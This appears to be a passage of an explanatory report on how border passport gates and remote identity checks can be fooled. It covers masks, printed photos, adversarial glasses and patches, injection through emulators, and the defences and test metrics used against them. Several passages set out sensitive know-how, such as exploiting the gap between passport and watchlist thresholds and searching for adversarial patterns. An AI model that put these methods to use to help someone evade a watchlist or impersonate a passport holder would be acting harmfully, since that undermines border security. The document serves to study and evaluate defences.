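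Some mix-ups of twins have causes other than the face recogniser. In 2026, British border staff questioned a woman returning from Romania because Romanian police had reported her for overstaying in the Schengen area. Her twin sister had made the trip in question, to Amsterdam, two days after the Entry/Exit System became fully operational. An expert who advises the European Parliament blamed mishandled data in Amsterdam and a poor check in Romania, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, which summarises a report by the news site Politico.

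### Printed photos, screens and masks

An attacker who doesn't look like the passport's holder can show the camera a likeness of the holder. This is a presentation attack, and the standards call the object a presentation attack instrument. A recogniser measures how similar two faces are without checking whether the one at the camera is real, so a good photo of the holder may score higher than the holder would nine years after the passport photo was taken.

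A printed photo takes the least effort, but it is flat and still. A video on a screen adds blinking and changes of expression. A paper mask with eye holes lets the wearer blink and turn their head, although the mask itself stays rigid. Moulded resin or silicone masks add the contours of a real face, and soft silicone can move a little with the wearer's muscles. Moulded masks cost more and require a better record of the passport holder's face than one passport photo provides.

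Some attacks rely on software choosing the wrong face in the frame. In an airport trial described below, testers wore T-shirts printed with the passport holder's face. If the face detector found the printed face first, it could pass that image on for comparison.

An impostor can use make-up, without a mask or screen, to look more like the person in the passport photo. The camera still records living skin, so Busch warns that checking for a live person is not enough, and that make-up is hard to treat as suspicious because honest travellers wear it too.

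### Hiding from a watchlist

A concealer uses similar means to avoid being recognised. Tricks that work against a camera scanning a crowd, such as turning the head away, are of little use at a gate, because it opens only after a match.

A concealer who travels on their own passport has to match the passport photo without matching the watchlist photo. Suppose the gate accepts a passport match at 0.50 and raises a watchlist alert at 0.65, since a search through many faces requires a stricter threshold. Without a disguise, the traveller scores 0.80 against the passport photo and 0.75 against the watchlist photo, which triggers an alert. If a disguise cuts both scores by a fifth, to 0.64 and 0.60, the gate opens without raising an alert.

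These scores are invented, and a real concealer would not know them, but they show how two thresholds that are sensible for other reasons can leave a gap. An operator could narrow it by searching the watchlist with the chip photo as well as the probe photo, because a disguise worn on the day does not alter the photo on the chip. It does not alter fingerprints either, so they also help where the authorities hold them.

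Covering part of the face may not be enough to escape a search, as the UK gates' experience with face masks suggests.

### What fake-face detectors measure

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is meant to verify that the face in front of the camera is live and undisguised. Busch divides the methods into those that need special hardware or the traveller's cooperation and those that only analyse the camera's ordinary images.

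Texture analysis can work from a single image. Paper has a grain, printers leave dots, and a silicone mask may lack pores. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and produce wavy bands. Like a single-image morph detector, a classifier learns these traces from labelled examples and can fail when they are missing or hidden, as may happen with a finer print, an unfamiliar mask material or a blurred image.

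Depth sensors measure the distance to many points on the face. On a print or a screen, these points lie on a flat surface, so the nose does not project as it does on a real face. In principle, this difference reliably exposes flat copies, but a moulded mask has a nose of the right shape.

Infrared cameras pick up differences in how materials reflect infrared light, which people cannot see. Many screens emit almost no infrared, so the face they display does not appear in an infrared image. Paper and mask materials often reflect infrared differently from skin, but the difference depends on the wavelength and the material, and some materials come close to skin. In *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Multispectral Facial Presentation Attack Detection*, Sánchez-Sánchez, Conde and colleagues applied a neural network to images taken at several wavelengths, with border gates in mind.

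Motion analysis checks for blinking, or for a face that moves separately from its background. It detects a still photo, but a video of a blinking face can pass the blink test, as can a person wearing a paper mask with eye holes. A challenge-response check asks the traveller for an unpredictable movement, such as turning the head to the left. This stops prerecorded video, but a person in a mask can still make the movement. So can someone using software that alters their face live, though this is mainly a problem for checks by phone. Biometric Update's *Growing role of biometrics in everyday life demands urgent deepfake response* reported in April 2026 that such software was undermining challenge-response checks.

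Combining presentation attack detection (PAD) methods catches some attacks that a single method would miss. A screen that passes a motion check may fail an infrared one, and a mask that passes a depth check may fail a texture check. But PAD can't stop the simplest fraud at the gate, in which a look-alike presents an uncovered face, because that face is real and alive.

### Why one error rate is not enough

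The international standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD), ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks.

The standard requires a separate APCER for each "species" of artefact, meaning objects made by the same method but showing different people. Suppose a detector misses 1 of 100 prints, 2 of 100 screens and 8 of 10 silicone masks. The pooled error rate is only 5.2%, but an attacker who knows to use a silicone mask will get past the detector 80% of the time.

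Detection results for one species of attack cannot be assumed to hold for another. A detector that catches every printed photo may still miss a resin mask, because the mask may show none of the signs that give prints away. Results can also change within a species if the attacker uses a different printer or batch of silicone. A certificate stating that a product detected all attacks therefore needs to list the attacks tested.

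A small test leaves a detector's miss rate uncertain. If the detector catches all six masks it is shown, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 attempts without a miss.

Both rates describe the detector alone. To get through the gate, an artefact must also match the passport photo. If a crude mask passes the detector 40% of the time and half of those attempts match, the attacker's chance is 20%. A good print of the holder would almost always match, so its chance of getting through depends mainly on the detector.

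### NIST's tests in 2023

NIST published its first evaluation of presentation attack detection (PAD) software in September 2023. It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of attack. In some, the attacker tried to impersonate another person, for example by holding up that person's photo or wearing a sophisticated mask of their face. In others, the attacker tried to avoid being recognised, for example by wearing an N95 mask to hide part of the face.

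Results varied widely. Some developers' algorithms caught two or three types of attack, but none caught them all, according to Ngan, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. Combining the scores of four leading algorithms on the impersonation test worked better than using any one of them, presumably because each missed different attacks.

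Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that the best software was good enough for businesses to be confident of catching most spoofing attempts, at least on laboratory evidence. Catching most attempts may be enough for a company facing thousands of crude frauds, but it is less reassuring at a border, where a determined attacker will look for the type of artefact that the software misses.

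Silicone masks were difficult to detect without also flagging honest people. Only three algorithms kept the share of honest people wrongly flagged (the BPCER) below 5% in that test, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which relays an announcement by one of the three developers. The article treats 5% as the highest acceptable rate for a working system. At passport gates, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms for every million honest travellers.

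A border agency cannot use these results to predict how well its own gates would do. NIST tested passive software, which works on ordinary images and requires no action from the person. As the face recognition company Paravision points out in *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)*, the test excluded infrared cameras and depth sensors, which can be built into a gate. NIST also withheld details of the attacks and did not describe some types at all. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test, but it also prevents buyers from checking whether the masks resembled those an attacker would use. The figures are a baseline from 2023, and both masks and detectors may have improved since.

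### The trial at Madrid-Barajas

*Face Recognition-based Presentation Attack Detection in a Two-step Segregated Automated Border Control* describes a rare public test at a real border. In December 2016, Ortega del Campo, Conde and colleagues tried six kinds of artefact on a pilot system from the European research project ABC4EU in the international arrivals hall of Terminal 4S at Madrid-Barajas airport.

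The system split the check between two machines. At a kiosk, the traveller presented a passport, and the software compared a live photo with the one on the chip. At a separate gate, the software took another live photo and compared it with the one taken at the kiosk. An attacker could therefore target either machine, for example by stealing the passport of someone who had already registered.

The researchers used the genuine passports of nine people and made artefacts showing their faces: printed photos, paper masks with the eyes cut out, videos on a screen, resin masks, printed T-shirts and printed morphs. They presented the morphs only to the camera and left the original photos in the passports. Each presentation received a score for how likely it was to be genuine. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

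| Threshold | Kiosk: attacks missed | Kiosk: honest people flagged | Gate: attacks missed | Gate: honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76.1% | 0% | 82.8% | 0% |
| 70 | 32.6% | 0% | 65.5% | 0% |
| 80 | 17.4% | 6.7% | 58.6% | 0% |
| 90 | 10.9% | 73.3% | 44.8% | 0% |
| 95 | 2.2% | 100% | 20.7% | 14.3% |

Ortega del Campo and colleagues recommend a threshold of 80 at the kiosk and 95 at the gate, where the average of the two error rates is lowest. At these settings, the detector would have missed about one attack in six at the kiosk and one in five at the gate. They chose the thresholds on the same presentations they used to measure the errors, which tends to make the reported error rates too low.

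Error rates differed greatly between types of artefact. The next table gives each type's error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, and the number of attempts the paper lists for it.

| Artefact | Kiosk | Attempts | Gate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 20.0% | 9 | 20.7% | 4 |
| Paper mask | 3.3% | 9 | 20.7% | 5 |
| Video on a screen | 15.1% | 5 | 17.1% | 6 |
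| Resin mask | 0% | 6 | 0% | 6 |
| Printed morph | 0% | 8 | 50.0% | 7 |
| Printed T-shirt | 25.8% | 7 | 0% | 2 |

The resin mask was the most elaborate artefact but the easiest to detect, while a plain printed photo was among the hardest, so more effort does not always make an attack better. But six attempts at each machine are far too few to conclude that resin masks are harmless, and the perfect result for T-shirts at the gate is based on only two attempts.

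Security rules at a working border kept the number of test subjects small. The 6.7% false alarm rate at the kiosk comes from one false alarm in 15 honest presentations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The paper's list of attempts at the kiosk adds up to 60, but its text gives the total as 61.

Morphs were easy to detect at the kiosk, but the detector did no better than chance at the gate. Ortega del Campo and colleagues attribute the gate's weaker results overall to the age of the photos. They made their artefacts from pictures taken a few days earlier, which resembled the kiosk's fresh photo more closely than the old one on the chip. An attacker who used a picture close to the passport photo could avoid that disadvantage at the kiosk. The researchers suggest that the gate compare each traveller with both the kiosk photo and the chip photo.

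The airport was not yet using the pilot's detector as a control, so these numbers describe its scores, not how many attackers would have entered Spain. In normal use, an officer would have investigated the alarms. Two years later, the European standards body CEN (2018) published a specification for PAD at automated borders. It sets out requirements and recommendations, including how to evaluate countermeasures, but does not describe the countermeasures technically.

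### With an officer watching

Busch calls passport gates "semi-supervised", meaning that travellers serve themselves with staff nearby. The presence of staff makes an attack that usually fails less useful. Suppose a method works 5% of the time. Someone alone with a system that allows unlimited attempts would have a 95% chance of success within about 60 tries, if each try were independent. At a gate where every failure led to an arrest, the same person would get one try, and a network sending many people would lose about 19 for each one who got through.

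Supervision works best against conspicuous artefacts. Anyone who sees a traveller holding a photo or tablet in front of their face will know something is wrong, and even a paper mask would look suspicious. An officer glancing from across the hall may not notice a realistic silicone mask. A look-alike behaves like everyone else in the queue, so the officer has nothing to notice.

Getting caught with a mask is also riskier than failing the face comparison as a look-alike. An officer who investigates a PAD alarm and finds a mask of another person has strong evidence of fraud. A traveller sent to an officer after a failed face comparison is usually an honest person with an old photo, so the officer may believe a look-alike who gives that explanation. An attacker who fears arrest therefore has good reason to prefer a borrowed passport to a mask, even if the mask would score higher in the face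 comparison.

An attacker's risk also depends on the airport. Frontex expects smuggling networks to seek out transit airports where they think controls are weak. It also says that smaller regional airports, whose staff may have little experience of document fraud, could become targets for illegal entry.

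## Patterns and images computed to mislead the recogniser

The recogniser compares embeddings, and changing a small part of an image can move its embedding a long way. An attacker can therefore use a computer to search for a pattern that moves their own embedding towards someone else's. Unlike a mask or a printed photo, the result doesn't have to look like that person. Such an adversarial pattern might go on a pair of glasses or a phone screen, or into the photo submitted to the passport office.

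### Searching for a pattern

The search is an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the attacker's face, *y* a photo of the person they want to match, *δ* the pattern and *f* the recogniser, which turns an image into an embedding. The attacker looks for the pattern that gives

max over *δ* in *S* of E_*t* [ cos( *f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *f*(*y*) ) ]

*S* is the set of patterns the attacker could wear or show, such as every possible colouring of one pair of spectacle frames. *t* stands for the conditions when the picture is taken, such as head angle and lighting, and E_*t* is the average over those conditions. Cos is the cosine similarity that a gate compares with its threshold. An attacker who wants to avoid being recognised, which researchers call dodging, makes *y* their own reference photo and looks for the minimum instead.

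The average matters because nobody can hold their head in exactly the planned position. Suppose one pattern gives a score of 0.80 when the attacker faces the camera, 0.30 when they turn slightly and 0.25 in dimmer light. Another gives 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52 in the same conditions. With a threshold of 0.50, the first works in one condition and the second works in all three. The second also has the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.45.

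A computed pattern can change the recogniser's score far more than a random one because every pixel is chosen to move the score in the same direction. Spectacle frames might cover about 3,000 pixels of a small face image. If each pixel could raise the score by 0.0002, and the effects simply added up, the total rise would be 0.6. With random colours, some pixels would raise the score and others would lower it, for a typical net change of about 0.01. In real recognisers the effects do not add up so simply, so the computer changes the pattern in small steps and recalculates how best to adjust the pixels after each one.

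### Printed glasses in 2016

*Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), is the best-known physical demonstration. They first let the computer alter any pixel of a face in a digital image. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure such small changes. They therefore confined the pattern to spectacle frames, where the colours could be as strong as a printer allowed.

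Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera with neutral expressions. They tested two recognisers, one trained to tell 10 people apart and the other trained on 143. For dodging, the glasses worked in 80% to 100% of the photos, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool the 10-person recogniser. The table shows the results for impersonation, and its last column counts only answers that met a confidence threshold.

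| Recogniser | Wearer | Target | Named as target | Named with enough confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Second | A colleague | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Third | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

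The glasses made the recogniser mistake the first wearer, a 41-year-old man, for a woman he did not resemble. But both recognisers chose the most likely name from a short list, which makes them easier to fool than a passport gate, which compares the traveller with one photo. The researchers also knew every detail of the recognisers.

### What the attacker knows about the recogniser

With full access to a recogniser, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score. With query access, they can only submit images and see the results, so they have to try many small changes and keep the ones that help. With no access, they compute the pattern on another recogniser and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

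An attacker is unlikely to have full access to a gate's recogniser, since manufacturers rarely publish the details (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*). Querying the recogniser at the gate itself is hardly more realistic. According to Cao and colleagues, a query-based attack usually takes between 10,000 and a million queries. At 20 seconds per attempt, 10,000 attempts would keep a gate busy for more than 55 hours, and an officer would step in long before that. A gate also reveals only whether it accepted the traveller, not the match score. An attacker with a copy of the same software could query it at home, but otherwise the attacker depends on transfer.

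Attacks can transfer between recognisers because those trained for the same task on similar photos tend to rely on similar features, but how well they transfer varies enormously. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif computed glasses to mislead recognisers that use near-infrared cameras, then tested them against other recognisers. The table gives the success rates of glasses computed for the LightCNN-DVG recogniser, when added to digital images and when worn by three people.

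| | Same recogniser | Closely related recogniser | Unrelated recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, digital | 100% | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Impersonation, digital | 91.0% | 67.0% | 0% |
| Dodging, worn | 100% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Impersonation, worn | 96.7% | 36.7% | 0% |

Impersonation transfers between recognisers less well than dodging. An attacker can dodge by moving their embedding away from its usual place in any of many directions, but to impersonate someone they must move it close to a particular point, which is in a different place in each recogniser's space. Real cameras and printers make transfer even less successful. Cohen and Sharif made no special effort to help the glasses transfer, and they expect that attackers who did would get better results.

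### McAfee's computed passport photo

An attacker can also put the computed image in the passport. Nobody then has to wear anything strange at the gate, and the image doesn't have to remain effective when captured by a live camera.

The security company McAfee tested this idea in the mock passport check that led its researchers to call for a standard. *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020) describes a man on a no-fly list whose accomplice applies for a passport. The photo has to look like the accomplice so that the passport office accepts it, but the recogniser has to match it to the banned man. Jesse Chick and a colleague, Steve Povolny, used their own faces for the test.

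The two researchers filmed themselves with a range of expressions and took 1,500 stills of each man from the video. They used these to train an image generator that turns pictures of one man into pictures of the other. They trained it to produce pictures that a second network classed as real faces, that resembled the right man, and that an open-source copy of Google's recogniser FaceNet mistook for the other man. Early pictures were blurry blends of the two. After a couple of hundred rounds of training, the researchers judged the best ones good enough for a passport.

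The researchers used an ordinary webcam in place of the gate's camera and a third man, Sam, as a control. With real photos on file, the system told the men apart. The researchers then replaced the stored photo with a computed picture of Chick. The system rejected Sam but accepted Povolny, who was playing the banned man, as Chick.

The experiment shows that such a photo can exist for one pair of men and one open recogniser. Chick gives no success rate, and the team never tested the photo on a commercial recogniser or a real gate. *Face scanners can be tricked*, in *Information Age*, also notes that nobody had tested the approach in the field. The recogniser's published accuracy was 99.63%, but the team measured about 95%.

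Biometric Update's *McAfee points to a potentially scary problem with facial biometrics* said that the plan relied on "as many fortuitous assumptions as a Mission Impossible movie". It works only if the passport office accepts the picture, the gate's recogniser makes the same mistake as the open one, and no official compares the traveller with the photo. Chick agrees that a person would probably notice the difference between the two men.

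Some of those assumptions look less far-fetched now. Passport offices have accepted morphs, and the Arc2Morph study found that morphs computed using one recogniser also fooled three commercial ones. But a morph visibly combines both faces. A photo that looks only like the accomplice has to depend more on the peculiarities of one recogniser, so it might stop working when the gate's operator updates the software, which could happen several times during a passport's ten-year life.

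### Attacks on real cameras since 2025

Most later research on physical attacks has also used things people can wear. *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists stickers and printed cloth masks among the successors to the glasses. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), make-up patterns have been hard to transfer to real conditions, but researchers have reported that 3D-printed facial textures can evade both recognisers and fake-face detectors.

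Four studies published between September 2025 and October 2026 tested attacks through real cameras, but none tested them at a passport gate.

#### A patch on the forehead

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern for a printed forehead patch for dodging. They used the similarity scores ArcFace returned for about 10,000 queries, then tried the patch on FaceNet without adapting it. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera and moving their heads slightly, once indoors and once in daylight. The software searched for each face in a large set of photos that included ten of the wearer.

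ArcFace picked the wrong person in 63% to 72% of the video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, even though the patch was not computed for FaceNet. Much of this apparent transfer was probably due to FaceNet's general sensitivity to a covered forehead. In a test on digital images, covering the forehead with a piece of another person's forehead, with no computed pattern, defeated FaceNet in 68% of attempts and ArcFace in only 6%. The computed patch raised these figures to 86% for FaceNet and 81% for ArcFace.

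#### A pattern on a phone screen

The strongest evidence that such patterns transfer to a commercial product comes from Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*. They computed each pattern to work on three open recognisers and displayed it on a phone held near the mouth. Their target was a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect.

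Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version of the method, compared with 24% to 28% for older patterns shown in the same way. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect. The volunteers were authorised users trying not to be recognised, so the study did not test impersonation. Leonenkova and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer but did not test any proprietary defences. At a supervised gate, a phone held in front of the face would be about as noticeable as a printed photo.

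#### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (July 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a wire coil to induce faint stripes in the picture from an unmodified phone. They did not compute the stripes to mislead any particular recogniser. They displayed photos of 50 people on a laptop, filmed the screen with the phone and ran seven recognisers on the footage.

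At a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rate rose from 0.7% to 100% for a recogniser built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and from 0% to 22% for VeriLook, a commercial product. For three others it rose from 5–6% to about 8%, and two large recognisers trained with the ArcFace method were unaffected.

These rates would not apply to a gate. The researchers compared frames from the same eight-second clip, while a gate compares a new image with a photo that may be years old. They set the thresholds using only 1,225 pairs of different people, so the threshold for a 0.1% false match rate depended on about one pair. The coil also had to be within a few centimetres of the phone. Someone who managed this at a gate would mainly cause refusals.

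#### A reflected face

In October, the same researchers used a stage illusion called Pepper's ghost, in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image so that it appears to float in front of the audience. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed glass between a face and the camera so that a second person's face appeared over the first. They report that this defeats the recogniser, presentation attack detection (PAD) and morph detection at the same time.

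The detailed results are much weaker than that. The researchers showed both faces on screens and used no live people. The table gives the share of video frames that each recogniser accepted as the person in the reflection, or as a third person whose face was not in the picture.

| Recogniser | Reflected person, false match rate 5% | Third person, 5% | Reflected person, 1% | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
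| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

The paper's headline success rate of almost 33% against ArcFace consists mostly of matches with a third person. These matches don't help an impostor at a 1:1 gate, who has to match the passport they present. Even the paper's stricter setting allows ten times as many false matches as Frontex recommends.

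The PAD result is weaker still. The three detectors accepted 80% to 95% of the frames with the reflection at full strength, but they also accepted 90% to 95% of the frames with no reflection. Those frames showed a laptop screen, which a detector should reject, so the detectors were failing even without the attack.

Four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the frames when set to flag 3% of genuine images. The one that missed 61% also missed every ordinary digital morph in a comparison test. At a border, morph detection is meant to check the passport photo, so an impostor has little need to get the live image past it. The study suggests that unattended kiosks need testing with reflections, but it does not show that one trick defeats all of a gate's checks.

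#### A trick with coloured light

An earlier experiment did beat a recogniser and a fake-face detector together. Cao and colleagues used a computer to search for colours of light that would make a detector accept a printed portrait, then lit portraits in those colours. The search needed only the detector's yes-or-no output. In physical tests, more than 96% of attempts got past the detector, and 88% passed the whole sequence of detection, image-quality check and face matching. Face matching was easy to pass because the portrait showed the right person. The attack suits an unattended door better than a passport gate, where the attacker would have to hold up a photo and change the lighting in front of staff.

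#### What dodging achieves at a gate

The patch, the phone and the coil mainly prevent recognition, so at a gate they could help only a concealer facing a face watchlist. That person still has to match their own passport, and a pattern that lowers the score against one photo of the wearer will tend to lower it against the others. An attacker could in principle search for a pattern that lowers the watchlist score while preserving the passport score, but none of the four studies tried this.

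### Defences inside the recogniser

The standard defence is adversarial training. While the recogniser is learning, its developers keep computing patterns that fool it and add them to the training images, labelled with the correct names. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, this takes more computing, lowers accuracy on ordinary photos, and may protect only against the kinds of attack used in training.

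Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, showed how serious that limitation is. They took recognisers trained to resist tiny changes spread over the whole image and attacked them with the 2016 glasses, added digitally. Under strong attacks, even the best version's accuracy fell below 40%, and it had also lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photos. It did much better against the tiny changes, which shows that the training had worked against the threat it was designed for.

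Certified defences guarantee mathematically that small enough changes to an image cannot alter the recogniser's answer. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that the recogniser gives most often. If nearly all the copies agree, a formula gives a size below which no change to the image can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

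Glasses change an image by far more than any such limit allows. If the recogniser gives the same answer for 99.9% of the noisy copies, and the noise is the strongest Wu and colleagues tried, the guarantee covers changes up to a size of about 3.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Frames covering 6.5% of an image 224 pixels square contain about 9,800 colour values. Changing each by 0.5 gives a change of size 0.5 × √9,800, or about 49, so the guarantee is still valid but doesn't apply to the glasses. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy with smoothing fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

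Input filtering cleans the image before recognition, for example by compressing or smoothing it, which can remove faint digital noise. It is less promising against a physical pattern, which the attacker has already computed to survive printing and being captured by a camera. Other software tries to detect adversarial images and reject them, but Kilany and Mahfouz report that attackers can bypass many of these detectors. Most of the detectors have also worked on faces only when the set of people was small and fixed, whereas new people pass through a passport gate all day.

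Using two or more recognisers and requiring them all to accept the traveller looks more useful against impostors. In Cohen and Sharif's tests, no one wearing glasses computed for LightCNN-DVG managed to impersonate someone else on the unrelated recogniser, so a gate that used both would have refused all the wearers. The recognisers would have to differ in design and training, since related ones share weaknesses. Attackers can also compute a pattern against several recognisers at once, as Leonenkova and colleagues did. A second recogniser would also turn away more honest travellers, as an added morph detector would.

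The two studies by Fitzsimmons and Czajka show why choosing a single resistant recogniser is risky. Their July study recommended ArcFace training as the best defence against interference, but in their October study the recogniser named ArcFace accepted the wrong person more often than any other tested. MagFace resisted the reflections best, but it rejected almost 15% of genuine comparisons even when there was no attack.

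Depth sensors should expose the flat portrait under coloured light, and perhaps the reflected face, although neither study tested such sensors. They would not expose printed glasses or a forehead patch, because the face underneath is real and has the right shape.

Near-infrared cameras can also be fooled. Cohen and Sharif found that printed glasses worked for dodging in 98% of attempts and for impersonation in 78%, averaged over six infrared recognisers. They tested three wearers in one dark room. A gate that required a match in both visible and infrared light would be harder to fool, because ink with the right colour in visible light may not have the right brightness in infrared, but they did not test that combination. They suggest having staff make sure that people wear nothing on their faces, which is simpler and can be done immediately.

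### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Suppose a supplier adds a filter and shows that it stops 95% of known adversarial patterns. Those patterns were computed for a recogniser without the filter, so the 95% applies only to attackers who do not know about it. An attacker who does know can include the filter in the search. If *D* is the filter, they replace *f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)) in the formula with *f*(*D*(*t*(*x* + *δ*))) and look for a pattern that still works after filtering. If the defence is a detector, they reject any pattern that it would flag.

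Researchers call this adaptive testing, and many published defences have failed it. According to Wu and colleagues, by 2019 more sophisticated attacks had defeated many defences soon after publication. They proposed training recognisers on images partly covered by a computed rectangle, which is closer to what glasses or a sticker would do. This defence worked well in their tests, which included attacks by someone with full access.

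Cohen and Sharif later trained an infrared recogniser in the same way and computed new glasses specifically for it. People wearing the glasses still succeeded at dodging in 97% of attempts. Impersonation succeeded in 37%, compared with 67% to 100% for the five undefended recognisers, so the defence made impersonation harder but barely affected dodging. The result does not contradict the earlier one, because the recogniser and type of camera were different, but it shows that passing one demanding test is not enough to establish that a defence works.

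An attack's measured success depends on the testers' skill as well as their access to the recogniser. Cohen and Sharif tried six formulas for the goal of impersonation against the same recogniser, with the same full access, and the success rate ranged from 72% to 91%. A defence that appears to stop a quarter of attacks may only have been tested against a poorly designed search.

It is reasonable to test a gate against someone with full access to its software, even though real attackers will probably have none, because gates stay in service for years, suppliers sell the same software to many customers, and a copy may leak. A border agency can run these tests alongside attacks computed on other recognisers. Attacks with full access show how vulnerable the gate could be if attackers obtained the software, while attacks computed on other recognisers give a better idea of what someone could do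 today. If the attacks with full access succeed and the others fail, the gate's safety depends on keeping the software secret.

Such tests also need many pairs of attackers and targets. Cohen and Sharif took ten photos for each of 18 combinations of a wearer, a target and a recogniser. In 12 combinations every photo succeeded, and in two none did. More photos of the same three people would have added little information. An impostor with several passports to choose from can also exploit the difference between pairs by computing a pattern for each passport on a recogniser at home and travelling on the one that works best.

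## Photos submitted by phone and injected images

Someone who applies for a travel permit from home has the capture software on their own phone and can practise with it repeatedly, with no officer to step in after a failed attempt. Several governments now accept photos this way, as banks do when they open accounts. The European research project SafeTravellers is testing enrolment before travel, according to Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems*.

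In a remote check, the applicant's phone replaces the gate's passport reader and camera, so an attacker may be able to falsify the passport photo, the live photo or both. Ngan and Grother list remote enrolment among three concerns behind research on morphs. They point out that an attacker could also put a morph on a fake document. A gate's signature check would reject that document, but a remote check that doesn't read the chip might accept it.

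### In front of the camera or behind it

An applicant can hold a printed photo or a screen up to the phone, which is the same presentation attack that people attempt at gates. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false image into the software in place of the camera's output.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft international standard, describes two ways to inject images. The attacker can give the software a false camera, such as a program that imitates a camera (a virtual camera) or one that imitates a whole phone on a computer (an emulator). Or the attacker can leave the real camera running and replace its images before they reach the rest of the software. Both methods require some control over the device, which applicants have when they use their own phones but travellers don't have at a gate.

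The injected material may be a recording of the real passport holder, an altered video or an entirely generated face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) distinguishes an impostor who plays a prepared video from one who sits in front of a real camera while software swaps their face for the holder's. In the second case, the false face blinks and turns when the impostor does.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) relies on signs of an object in front of the lens. An injected recording of the real holder contains none, because it shows a live, undisguised person, and its only fault is that the person isn't there now. PAD software may still detect flaws in a face swap, such as blurring around the mouth, but it can't determine where a flawless image came from.

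*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on European age checks for adult websites. Presentation attacks succeeded 5 times out of 10, and attacks through an emulator succeeded 9 times out of 10. Ten attacks of each kind are too few to measure the difference well. An age check is also easier to pass than an identity check, because the face only has to look adult rather than match a passport.

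### Australia's travel authority app

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Australian ETA App* (2023) is an unusually frank account of such attacks on a government service. It describes the phone app for obtaining an Electronic Travel Authority (ETA), a digital visa then available to citizens of 34 countries. The department launched the app in October 2020, tried it with eight countries and ran its integrity features in "silent mode" before extending it to the rest.

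The applicant scans the passport's data page, holds the phone against the passport to read the chip, and takes a live photo. The software tests that photo for liveness and compares it with the passport photo. A travel agent may do this on their own phone after entering an accreditation number from IATA, the airlines' trade association, but the applicant must be physically present, according to the industry guidance in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Australian ETA App*.

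In a 2025 presentation, *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince, an official at the department, showed what some users had submitted instead of a live photo. In most cases, he said, the department suspected travel or immigration agents who made money arranging visas. The presentation ranks these submissions by the skill and tools they required.

| Difficulty | What people submitted | What they needed |
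|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A photo of a printed picture or of a face on a monitor | Simple techniques |
| Simple | A picture with a new background or an added moustache; an agent's own photo laid over the one in a chipless passport | Some knowledge and everyday tools |
| Sophisticated | Suspected morphs; altered images sent through phone emulators | Some knowledge and specialist tools |

Many of the trivial and simple attacks used what Prince calls hill climbing, in which the user makes a small change, sees whether the app accepts the picture, and tries again. This is a crude version of the query-based search in the previous section.

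For the chipless passport, the agent covered the customer's printed photo with their own photo and then took a live picture of themselves. The liveness test had no fake to detect because the agent was alive and undisguised, and the two photos matched because both showed the agent rather than the customer.

In the emulator pictures, the inner part of each traveller's face appeared to sit in the middle of the same man's head, above the same yellow shirt. Prince suggests that this helped the pictures meet the quality rules while still matching the passport. Some features looked AI-generated, but the department had no original photos to compare and could not be certain that the pictures were morphs.

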